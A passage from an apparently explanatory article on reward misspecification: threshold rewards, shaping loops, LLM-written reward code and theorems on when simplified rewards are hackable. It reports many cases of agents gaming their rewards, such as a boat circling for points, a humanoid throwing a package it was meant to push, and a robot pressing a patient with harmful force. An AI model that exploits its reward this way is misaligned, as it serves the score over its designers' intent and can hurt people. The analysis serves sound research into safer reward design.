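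The edges of the reward boxes were badly placed in three experiments. When the program made the comparisons, the box with the highest reward was too tall, and some of the trained agents stopped just below the food. When the 62 people made them, a large positive box covered the whole upper third of the maze, so the agent solved most of the maze and then had no incentive to go on to the food. Bewley and Lecue suspect this happened because most of the recorded runs that reached the upper third also reached the food. With scores spread evenly over steps, the algorithm couldn't identify the last part of the run as the part that mattered.

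The third failure occurred when one person gave feedback while the agent was training. The researchers froze the tree after 100 of the 400 training episodes, and the agent continued training. The box with the highest reward was in the right place but extended beyond the food, and the agent sometimes stopped short of the food. The agent quickly scored high on the learned reward, but its score on the original reward gradually fell after the freeze.

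The LunarLander agent failed in the same way when the researchers froze its reward tree halfway through 200 episodes. That tree did not test vertical speed, and the lander crashed. A fast descent reaches the highest-reward box sooner, so without a speed test the tree actively encouraged fast descents.

For both tasks, the researchers then spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training. The person comparing behaviors could now see the agent stopping short of the food or descending too fast, and rank that behavior lower. In FoodLava, the highest-reward box shrank until it no longer extended beyond the food, and the agent reliably reached the food. In LunarLander, the tree gained its speed threshold of −0.55, and the agent learned to slow down before landing. Scores on the original reward almost matched those of agents trained on it directly, and did not decline later.

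The new trees were visibly better, but some of the improvement in the second runs may have come from lower optimization pressure instead of better edges, because the agent had less time to exploit a fixed tree. The number of episodes after the freeze fell from 300 to 100 in FoodLava and from 100 to 10 in LunarLander. The experiment also included only one run of each kind, and one of the two researchers gave the feedback.

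Even a well-placed edge is rarely exact. In a successful FoodLava run, the box with the highest reward began at 7.95 horizontally and 8.06 vertically, when both should have been 8. That leaves a strip 0.05 wide where an agent could collect the full reward without reaching the food. An error that small probably doesn't matter in a maze, but it might if the edge marked the side of a cliff.

### Margins under noise

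An agent with perfect control could stay exactly at a threshold. Real control is noisy, so the agent has to keep some distance from the threshold, and the reward determines how much.

Suppose an aircraft should stay above an altitude limit, but flying higher is costly, perhaps because its target is low. Each unit above the limit costs 1 per step, and each step below the limit costs 10. The aircraft aims for a height of m units above the limit, and random disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 move it up or down (following the usual bell-shaped normal distribution). Its expected cost per step is

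m + 10 × Φ(−m),

where Φ(−m) is the probability that a disturbance pushes the aircraft below the limit.

| Height aimed for, m | Steps below the limit | Expected cost, penalty 10 | Expected cost, penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.00 | 50.00 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.59 | 16.87 |
| 1.66 | 4.8% | 2.14 | 6.51 |
| 2.72 | 0.3% | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Climbing further always lowers the reward by 1 per unit, but it also reduces the expected penalty at a rate of 10 times the height of the bell curve at m, which shrinks as m grows. The two effects balance where the curve's height is 0.1, at about 1.7 units, so the best policy breaks the limit on about 5% of steps. With a penalty of 10, the agent earns more reward by accepting some breaches than by climbing far enough to prevent them, so the rule does not work as a prohibition.

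Raising the penalty tenfold, to 100, moves the best height to about 2.7 units and cuts breaches to about 0.3% of steps. The margin grows by only one unit because the tail of the bell curve is so thin. No finite penalty brings the breach rate to zero. If the penalty is below about 2.5, the agent does best with no margin.

Better control makes the agent fly closer to the limit, so it does not widen the safety margin. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the penalty stays at 10, the best height drops from 1.7 units to 1.0. Breaches fall only to 2%, whereas they would almost vanish if the aircraft stayed at 1.7.

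In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) observed agents flying close to a limit in this way. In one of their three simulated tasks, an aircraft has 20 steps to chase an erratically moving jet without dropping below an altitude of 50. A program compared pairs of runs using a hand-written reward, which subtracts 100 for each step below 50 and 1 for each unit the distance to the jet is above or below 20. From 1,000 comparisons, the algorithm grew a tree with 17 leaves.

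Agents using the tree learned to fly just above the altitude limit of 50. Of 500 recorded flights, 8 (1.6%) dropped below it. The share of steps below the limit can't have been higher and was probably lower, since a single dip makes the whole flight count as a breach. These figures aren't directly comparable with the worked example, because the study doesn't report a noise level and height carried no fixed penalty. Flying just above the limit was also correct by the study's own standard, because the hand-written reward had a cut-off at the same altitude. It would be an exploit only if 50 were a rough proxy for some broader notion of safe flying.

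The same tree contains a real case of an agent gaining nothing within a box. The tree never learned that the ideal distance was 20, and its lowest distance cut-off was 43.3, so below that, getting closer to the ideal didn't in itself earn a higher reward. Bewley and colleagues suggest that too few of the comparisons depended on this difference. The altitude cut-off was much easier to learn. Only 30 steps from four flights had fallen below an altitude of 50, but the program had compared those flights 49 times with flights from the neighbouring box, and had ranked the other flight higher every time.

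The missing distance cut-off did no visible harm. Agents using this tree scored slightly better on the hand-written reward than agents that used the hand-written reward itself. The tree also penalized moving away from the jet, which may have compensated for the missing cut-off. But this tree was the best of ten, and a tree that Bewley and colleagues grew with the original splitting rule doesn't appear to have placed the altitude cut-off precisely.

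*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses Bewley and Lecue's algorithm as an example of an interpretable reward. Like that algorithm, *DT-PBO* (2025) grows trees directly from pairwise comparisons, but it uses them to search for the option a person likes best, not to train an agent. An uncertainty estimate for each leaf helps it choose the next comparison. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) points out a limitation of a 2023 method whose tree tests the differences between two options. Such a tree assumes that the trade-off between two goals is the same over their whole range. It could test whether one option is five units higher than the other, but not whether an option is above 50.

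### A step in place of a bell curve

Treating everything in a box as equally good may seem a harmless simplification. Skalse and colleagues give an example in which it isn't. The true reward is a bell curve over positions on a line, highest at the ideal position. The proxy is a step function, which pays a constant amount near the ideal position and nothing further away. These numbers illustrate the example, with a step that pays 1 within two units of the ideal:

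| Position | Distance from ideal | True reward (bell curve) | Proxy (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.32 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The step turns some of the bell curve's differences between positions into ties and never reverses the order of any two positions. But suppose the agent is at B and can either stay there or move to A or C with equal probability. Staying earns 0.32 on the true reward and 1 on the proxy. Moving earns an average of 0.51 on the true reward but only 0.5 on the proxy. Moving is better under the true reward and staying is better under the proxy, so the pair is hackable.

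The reversal occurs because the return is an average, which depends on how much outcomes differ as well as how they rank. The step sets the gain from B to C at zero, but the true gain is about twice the loss from B to A. In practice, agents rarely face a coin toss, but they often face moves that usually help and sometimes fail. An agent near the inside edge of a box will refuse every such move, even if the designer would accept the risk.

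Training on a hackable reward can still go well. If the agent can move to C with certainty and stay there, doing so is the best policy under both rewards. But the step doesn't reward the agent more for C than for B. Skalse and colleagues use the example to introduce a much more general theorem about simplified rewards.

### Bonus targets and reported income

Employers have long used thresholds in pay, and economists have studied how employees respond. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel Prize lecture in economics, describes a salesperson who receives a fixed bonus for passing a monthly sales target. Near the end of the month, a salesperson who is either still far from the target or already past it may push sales into the next month to get a head start.

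Suppose the target is 100 sales a month and the salesperson would normally make 90 in January and 90 in February, earning no bonus. Delaying ten sales from January to February changes the totals to 80 and 100, which earns one bonus although the company has sold nothing extra. Under linear pay of 10 per sale, the salesperson earns 1,800 either way. Every sale adds the same amount, so shifting sales between months gains nothing.

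In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987), Holmström and Milgrom model a worker who, in the simplest case, makes one sale or none in each period and can adjust their effort based on everything that has happened so far. The employer pays at the end and may use any rule based on the full record. They prove that if the worker's attitude to risk doesn't depend on their wealth and effort has a financial cost, the best rule is a base payment plus a fixed amount per sale. They attribute this partly to the worker's range of strategies, which allows the worker to "undermine and exploit complicated, nonlinear functions" of the accounts.

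A threshold can work very well when the agent has few choices. Holmström recalls an example by the economist James Mirrlees in which a worker's output is effort plus normally distributed noise. The employer pays a fixed wage if output is above a cut-off and imposes a severe punishment if it is below. By lowering the cut-off and making the punishment harsher, the employer can get as close as they like to the ideal outcome, because very low output is overwhelming evidence of low effort. But the scheme depends on the worker choosing a level of effort only once. It performs poorly if the worker can watch the results come in and adjust, because the cut-off is then easy to game.

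The comparison is limited because the salesperson's trick requires a threshold on a running total, whereas the trees in the docking, landing and maze examples test the situation at each moment. The trick would work on a reward that gave a bonus for covering a certain distance in each episode, if the agent could carry progress over to the next one. Linear pay protects only against this kind of gaming. Holmström's later work with Milgrom shows that such pay can still draw effort away from whatever the employer doesn't measure, much as linear rewards do.

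Company accounts provide evidence that managers respond to thresholds in practice. Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, a working paper for an article published in 1985, studied bonus plans with this formula:

bonus pool = p × (earnings − floor), with a minimum of zero and sometimes a cap.

Standard Oil of California, for example, set aside 2% of the amount by which its income exceeded 6% of its capital. Managers can't easily change how much a company earns, but accounting rules let them move some income from one year to another. Suppose the floor is 100, the cap takes effect at 200, and a manager can move up to 20.

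| Earnings before adjustment | Earnings reported | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | The floor is out of reach, so the manager saves income for next year |
| 150 | 170 | More income now means a larger and more certain bonus |
| 215 | 200 | Income above the cap earns nothing this year but may do so next year |

Healy tested these predictions on 94 of the 250 largest industrial companies in the United States, 30 of which had both a floor and a cap. He measured accruals, the difference between reported earnings and the cash that came in from operations. In companies with both limits, accruals were more often negative when earnings were below the floor or above the cap than when earnings were between the two. In companies with only a floor, average accruals were lower when earnings were below it, as predicted, but negative accruals were no more common.

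Another weakness in the evidence about the floor is that Healy put a year in the low group if reported earnings, which already include accruals, fell short of the floor. Years with negative accruals were therefore more likely to end up in that group for reasons unrelated to bonuses. The evidence about the cap is stronger, because Healy also compared companies with similar cash flows. In nine of ten such comparisons, companies above their cap had lower accruals than companies with no cap. When earnings were below the cap, companies with a cap had higher accruals than those without one, also in nine of ten comparisons. Formal changes of accounting method didn't follow this pattern, perhaps because a company can't switch methods back and forth every year.

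Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995), in *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings*, used confidential data on individual executives' bonus plans. Like Healy, they found evidence that managers shift income downwards when their bonuses are at the maximum. The more recent *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* is more cautious. It argues that much of the evidence comes from years of extreme performance, and that many of the studies predate reforms to bonus plans. It also points out that chief executives respond to analysts' expectations and the value of their shares as well as to their bonuses, which makes the effect of any one threshold hard to isolate. A reinforcement learning agent normally has only one reward, so its response to a threshold should be easier to see.

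## How reward code pays for shortcuts

A weighted sum or a tree scores each moment using only what is true at that moment. A program can also store what happened earlier in the run, respond to events such as picking something up, and call other functions to measure things. Programmers mostly use this freedom to add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. An agent rewarded only for finishing a long task may never finish it by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from.

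A bonus can go wrong if the agent can collect it repeatedly, or if it rewards an event that usually accompanies success instead of success itself. A weighted sum can contain the same mistakes, but they are easier to make in a program, where each bonus is one more `if` statement.

A program can also misread a quantity. The docking program adds 10 if the robot is touching the dock and `speed < 0.2`. Suppose the simulator supplies a signed velocity, which is negative when the robot moves towards the dock. A robot that rams the dock at full speed then has a "speed" of −1.0, which is below 0.2, so it gets the bonus for a gentle arrival. Every line of the program looks correct, and only someone who knows the simulator's sign convention would notice the fault. (A simulator bug is a different problem, in which the program reads the quantity correctly but the simulated physics is wrong.)

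### The key and the door

An agent has to pick up a key and open a door. Opening the door ends the run and pays 1. To help the agent along, the programmer adds a bonus of 0.2 for having the key, which could take any of these forms:

```
# A: on every step with the key
if holding_key:
    r += 0.2

# B: at every pickup
if just_picked_up_key:
    r += 0.2

# C: at the first pickup only
if just_picked_up_key and not memory["paid"]:
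    r += 0.2
    memory["paid"] = True
```

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that holds the key forever under version A gets a total discounted reward of 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.99² + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 and stops the bonus.

| Behaviour | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key, then open the door | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Hold the key forever | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
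| Pick up the key and drop it, over and over | 10.05 | 10.05 | 0.2 |

A time limit doesn't solve the problem, since holding the key for 100 steps is still worth 12.7. A moderately smaller bonus doesn't solve it either. Delaying the door by one step reduces its reward by 1%, or 0.01, so the agent gains by waiting if the bonus is above 0.01 per step.

Version C removes the loop, but it can still reward an unnecessary detour. Suppose there is also an unlocked door ten steps away, with the same reward of 1. Going straight there is worth 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90. If the agent instead fetches the key at step 5 and reaches the unlocked door at step 25, it gets 0.19 + 0.78 = 0.97. It therefore takes 15 extra steps to fetch a key it doesn't need.

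### The boat and the bicycle

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an often-cited case of reward hacking, in which an agent was trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

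In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They wrote that "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). On each lap, the agent collected the bonus while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

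Klassen reduces this to a row of positions with the goal at one end. Each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives -1. Each trip forward and back therefore gives 1, so an agent that repeats it forever collects more reward than any agent that reaches the goal.

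### Bonuses that cancel out

The obvious repair for the bicycle is to charge as much for driving away as the agent earns for driving towards the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a potential, Φ(s), which is a number for how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

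F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted total of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential of every end state to zero, γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero. In a run that never ends, discounting shrinks that term to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return shifts by this same amount, however many loops the policy contains, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

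In the key example, the designer could set Φ to 0.2 when the agent has the key and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 for picking up the key, loses 0.002 on each further step with the key, and loses 0.2 if it drops it. It gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for opening the door.

- Holding the key forever earns 0.198 and then loses 0.198 in tiny instalments, for a total of 0.
- Picking up the key and dropping it earns 0.198 − 0.99 × 0.2 = 0, however often the agent repeats it.
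- Picking up the key and opening the door earns 0.198 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.99, exactly what it would earn without any bonus.

Ng and colleagues also show that potentials are essentially the only safe choice when the designer knows nothing about the environment. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other change may make a worse policy earn the most reward in some environment. They trace several well-known shaping "bugs" to bonuses that aren't based on potentials.

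The guarantee covers which policies score best, not how quickly the agent learns them. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without them whose initial estimates of future reward include the potential Φ. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at future reward. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state, which the designer normally doesn't know. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping also depends on the agent's initial estimates and the task's own rewards, and that shifting the potential can increase this benefit.

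Potentials can't correct an error in the base reward, the reward the designer adds them to. For the corridor robot, any potential adds the same amount to the returns for creeping and dashing, so dashing still has the higher return. The boat race is less clear-cut. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. But by OpenAI's account, the game didn't directly reward progress around the course, so the points for targets were effectively the base reward. Adding a potential to that score wouldn't have reduced the advantage of staying in the lagoon.

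### Language models as reward programmers

Language models now write a lot of reward code. In *Eureka*, a language model receives the source code of a simulated environment and drafts several reward functions. The system trains an agent on each, keeps the reward function whose agent performs best, and gives the language model statistics on how each part of the reward changed during training. The language model then writes the next batch. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that Eureka, using GPT-4, matched expert-written rewards in 83% of 29 environments, including one where a robot hand spins a pen.

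"Performs best" here means scoring highest on a measure that a person supplied. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes this as Eureka's main limitation. Optimization pressure also acts at two levels. Training searches for behaviour that scores well on the reward code, and Eureka searches for reward code whose agents score well on the measure. If the measure is wrong, Eureka's search favours code that exploits it.

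Many systems have followed Eureka. Cardenoso and Caarls's system has language models derive the measure from a written description of the task. They report that the average reward function it generates fails, so finding a good one takes several runs. *RF-Agent* searches a tree of candidate rewards, and *R²E* (2026) gives several copies of the language model different roles. Eureka's loop is still used for comparison. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), for example, ran a short version of it with GPT-6 Astra.

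*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods with equal training budgets and found surprisingly small differences between most of them. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped. Gains also shrank over successive rounds, probably because most of the generated programs were weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. A reward written as a program can therefore still push agents to extremes, as a linear reward does.

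### What goes wrong in generated code

In the most detailed study of failures in such code, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), Wang, Tang and colleagues asked a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write Python reward functions for 13 tasks. Nine were puzzles in MiniGrid, a library of grid worlds, and four were robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Most conditions had ten runs, each with a different random seed. Where a language model wrote the reward, each run also had its own generated function.

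Their audit of the generated functions found three kinds of failure:

- *Reward flooding*: small payments on every step swamp the reward for finishing. One function paid 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and finished the task only about 5% of the time. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, those steps are worth up to 2 in total.
- *Misunderstood interfaces*: the code misreads the environment. For example, MiniGrid's actions 0 and 1 turn the agent left and right, but a language model may take the action numbers for directions of movement. Some functions also looked up information that the environment didn't officially provide.
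- *Weak shaping*: the bonuses are too small to guide the agent. This was rarer, and hard to tell apart from a failure of training.

The researchers then let the language model revise its code. They trained an agent on each function for 500 episodes and measured its success rate and average reward. The language model received these figures with its previous code, a list of common mistakes, and a warning if the figures matched a known pattern, such as high reward with little success. After up to three such rounds, they trained a new agent for 3,000 episodes. These are the success rates for five of the puzzles:

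| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Human-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 (find a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor (a key task along a corridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup (find a key, open a door, fetch a box) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap (get past lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
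| FourRooms (find a goal in one of four rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The gains on the first two tasks were large, though results on KeyCorridor varied widely from run to run. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no shaping.

The key-holding bonus appeared in an actual DoorKey-8×8 run. The language model's first reward function gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door, but it also gave 0.01 for every step on which the agent had the key and the door was still closed. The agent succeeded 29% of the time. The first revision removed the repeated bonus and added a bonus for progress across the grid, and success rose to 67%. After two more revisions and full training, the success rate was 99%.

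The repeated bonus was exactly at the worked example's break-even point, where waiting gains 0.01 and loses 0.01. In DoorKey, though, opening the door earned its own bonus and led to the goal, so holding the key forever may not have earned the most reward. The bonus may have done harm by making the door less attractive while the agent was still learning. Because one revision changed several things at once, the run doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the bonus.

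### How much the diagnosis helped

Wang and colleagues ran several controls, and most of them weaken the conclusion that a language model can repair its own reward code once it knows what went wrong.

Neither extra training nor simply asking the language model again explains the gains. With the same total number of episodes, agents without shaping reached only 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor. When the language model received only the success rate and average reward, with no warnings or list of mistakes, agents reached 68.6% and 11.5%.

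But when the researchers restored the general list of mistakes and left out only the warnings specific to the run, success rose to 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining gap to the full method was too uncertain to count as a difference. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from advice the language model could have received before writing anything.

In the strictest test, three language models received that advice at the start, along with a complete description of the environment's interface. Each wrote a function for each of the two tasks, and the researchers compared agents trained on the first version with agents trained on the revised one. With Haiku 4.5, revision raised success on DoorKey-8×8 from 79.2% to 94.6% but lowered it on KeyCorridor from 52.1% to 46.5%. With the larger Claude Opus 5, success on KeyCorridor rose from 84.2% to 99.9%. None of the six differences was statistically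 significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The complete description eliminated the detectable interface errors, as every first and final function passed the automatic checks.

Plain selection, which generated two functions, revised them using only success rates and rewards, and kept the best, also did well. Its average was higher than that of diagnosis on both tasks, although the differences were again uncertain. This makes sense if the main problem is that some generated functions are good and others are terrible. In one experiment on DoorKey-8×8, the researchers trained agents on every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds. The choice of function accounted for about 96% of the variation in success, with a plausible range of 66% to 100%.

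The warnings could do harm. The system warned of reward hacking when average reward was above 0.5 and success was below 20%. On KeyCorridor, switching this warning off raised success from 71% to 100%, though with only three runs per condition. The warning was probably interrupting agents that were making real progress but hadn't yet reached the goal.

On locomotion tasks, the hacking warning was always false. HalfCheetah and Hopper reward a simulated body for moving forward and have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero, even when the reward was around 2,000. The system therefore reported hacking in every round, and the language model kept removing parts of the reward that worked. Replacing the test with one for falling or stagnant returns stopped the false alarms but brought no reliable improvement. On Hopper, keeping the original reward and training for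 longer produced an average return of 882, compared with 525 with the faulty warnings.

The audit remains largely valid despite these results, because a person who knew the list could look for flooding and misread interfaces in the code. The results give much weaker support to the idea that a few training statistics can reveal when an agent is exploiting the reward. High reward without success can also mean that the agent is still learning or that nobody has defined success.

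### Success in the wrong way

A success rate can also count an exploit as a success. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking up to a package, standing behind it and pushing it gently to a target. With reward code from Eureka, the humanoid threw the package instead. The package arrived, so the run counted as a success. Eureka couldn't correct this because its feedback consists of returns and statistics for each part of the reward, in which a throw and a push can look the same.

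Lee and colleagues added a model that uses videos of the agent to score each stage of the task and describe what went wrong, so that the next version of the code can address it. On four humanoid tasks, their agents followed the instructions more closely than Eureka's and succeeded about as often. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, both methods did well. An obvious weakness of the evidence is that another AI model, GPT-4.1, used videos to judge how well the agents had followed instructions.

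*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives reasons to distrust judgements from video. Two of its authors watched recordings and rated how far each agent had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark score on a set of simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but poorly on tasks in which a robot assists a patient (0.36) or a humanoid moves its whole body (0.26). Some things that matter, such as how hard a robot presses, are not visible in a video. In one task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. The agent scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

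The benchmark's own rewards could also be exploited. Of 67 agents trained to make the humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the two raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two simple controllers by hand. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both scored about as well as the trained agents. Two raters is a small sample, and a strange gait may not matter to every designer, but rocking in place is plainly not walking or crawling. A search that keeps whichever reward code scores highest on such a benchmark has no mechanism for rejecting code that produces that behavior.

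## The case that simpler rewards are more exploitable

The humanoid that threw its package and the lander that crashed both exploited something their rewards left out. A shorter reward leaves out more, so simpler rewards ought to be easier to exploit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems on omitted attributes support this conclusion, but they depend on assumptions about shared resources. Skalse and colleagues asked more generally when a designer can simplify a reward without creating any opportunity for exploits, and found that the conditions are very hard to meet.

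### Leaving out a room

Their test is whether the proxy and the true objective form a hackable pair, in which some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In symbols, some policies π and π′ satisfy

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy can count as unhackable even if it scores two policies equally when one is truly better. The definition ignores the route that training takes between policies, because that route is hard to predict. But whether a proxy is hackable does depend on the environment and on which policies the agent could follow.

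Skalse and colleagues illustrate the test with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A reward function assigns a number to each room, and the robot's return is the sum of the numbers for the rooms it cleans.

| True reward | Proxy | Worst reversal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | None | Unhackable |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) beats bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true 2) | Hackable |
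| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | None | Unhackable |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Attic and bedroom (proxy 2, true 2.5) beat kitchen alone (proxy 1, true 3) | Hackable |

The first two proxies leave out rooms, and the last two ignore differences between rooms. Skalse and colleagues conclude from these cases that, as a rule of thumb, a designer can leave details out if together they matter less than any single detail the reward keeps.

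The rule works when the rooms in the proxy are equally valuable, but it can fail when they aren't. Suppose the true reward for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is [3, 2.5, 1], and the proxy is [3, 2.5, 0], which leaves out only the least valuable room. Cleaning the attic alone scores 3 on both rewards, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 2.5 on the proxy and 3.5 on the true reward. The two rewards rank these options differently because the kitchen is worth 1, which is more than the 0.5 gap between the attic and the bedroom.

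For this kind of robot, a proxy is unhackable exactly when the rooms it omits are together worth no more than the smallest gap between any two different proxy totals. Longer rewards can make that condition harder to meet. Ten rooms worth about 1 each allow 1,024 combinations, with totals between 0 and about 10. If no two combinations tie, some pair must differ by less than about 0.01, and omitting anything worth more than that makes the proxy hackable.

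An unhackable proxy does not guarantee a good result. Under [1, 1, 0], a robot can earn the highest possible proxy return without ever cleaning the kitchen.

### What happens when the robot can toss a coin

So far the robot has followed a fixed plan. If it can also choose at random between plans, even the proxy [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable:

| Policy | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | True reward [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
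| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms with probability 5/12, otherwise none | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The main theorem in Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same return or ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does.

The proof is easiest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start of a run and remember the result. If the pair of rewards is unhackable and neither is constant across policies, some policy must be best under both rewards and another must be worst under both. The agent can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the expected return under each reward rises linearly from its lowest value to its highest.

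Any other policy π therefore has the same proxy return as the mixture at some λ = α, and the same true return as the mixture at some λ = β. For the attic-only policy, α is 1/2 and β is 1/3. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them (λ = 5/12 in this example) scores higher than π on one reward and lower on the other, so the pair is hackable. In an unhackable pair, α must equal β for every policy, so both rewards rank policies by the same number.

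Many agents have fixed action probabilities in each state, so they can't toss a coin once and stick to the result. In a hallway, an agent that mixes "left" and "right" chooses a direction again at every step. Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem to these agents using the fact that return is linear in visit counts. In the space of visit counts, points with the same proxy return lie on a flat surface, and so do points with the same true return. If the two surfaces through a point differ, they cross there, and the wedges between them contain policies that are better on one reward and worse on the other. In Karwowski and colleagues' terms, any angle greater than zero between the proxy and true reward makes the pair hackable.

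*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem differently, using small changes to a policy's action probabilities. Unless the proxy return and the true return increase fastest in the same direction at a given policy, some small change to that policy raises one and lowers the other.

The theorem still holds if a designer considers only good policies because training is unlikely to settle on bad ones. It applies to any set of policies that contains a small region in which every action probability can vary a little. This includes the set of policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, and the set of policies that are nearly deterministic.

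Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is almost certain to conflict somewhere with people's broader values. The step function from the discussion of thresholds is one example of an apparently harmless simplification that creates such a conflict.

### A short list of policies

The theorem relies on a continuous range of policies. For a finite set, such as the deterministic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions, Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy exists, meaning one that isn't constant and doesn't rank policies exactly as the true objective does.

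One can find an unhackable proxy by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite, avoiding any reward under which all the policies tie. Every preference between policies must reverse during the change, and it has to pass through a tie first. At the first new tie, no preference has reversed yet, so the reward at that point is unhackable. In the cleaning robot example, as the kitchen's reward falls from 1, the robot still earns more by cleaning the kitchen until the reward reaches 0. At 0, which gives the proxy [1, 1, 0], the robot is indifferent, and below 0 it would earn more by leaving the kitchen dirty.

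The 2022 theorem required only two policies with different visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. The corridor robot shows why. It has two deterministic policies, "always creep" and "dash", whose visit counts lie on a line because any two points do. If the true objective favours creeping, a proxy can only copy that ranking, reverse it or rate the two policies equally, so no useful unhackable proxy exists. Adding the coin-tossing robot doesn't help, since its visit counts lie on the same line.

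The corrected theorem is of limited use to a designer because it shows that some safe proxy exists, but not that a short or natural one does. A proxy that only makes some policies tie can be particularly hard to find. In one environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that giving three of the four deterministic policies the same return always forces the fourth to have that return too. Most training methods also pass through stochastic policies before reaching a deterministic one, and the stronger theorem applies to stochastic policies.

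### Larger reward models withstand more optimization

These theorems concern whether an exploit is possible. Experiments with reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict people's preferences, measure how much harm optimization does in practice.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

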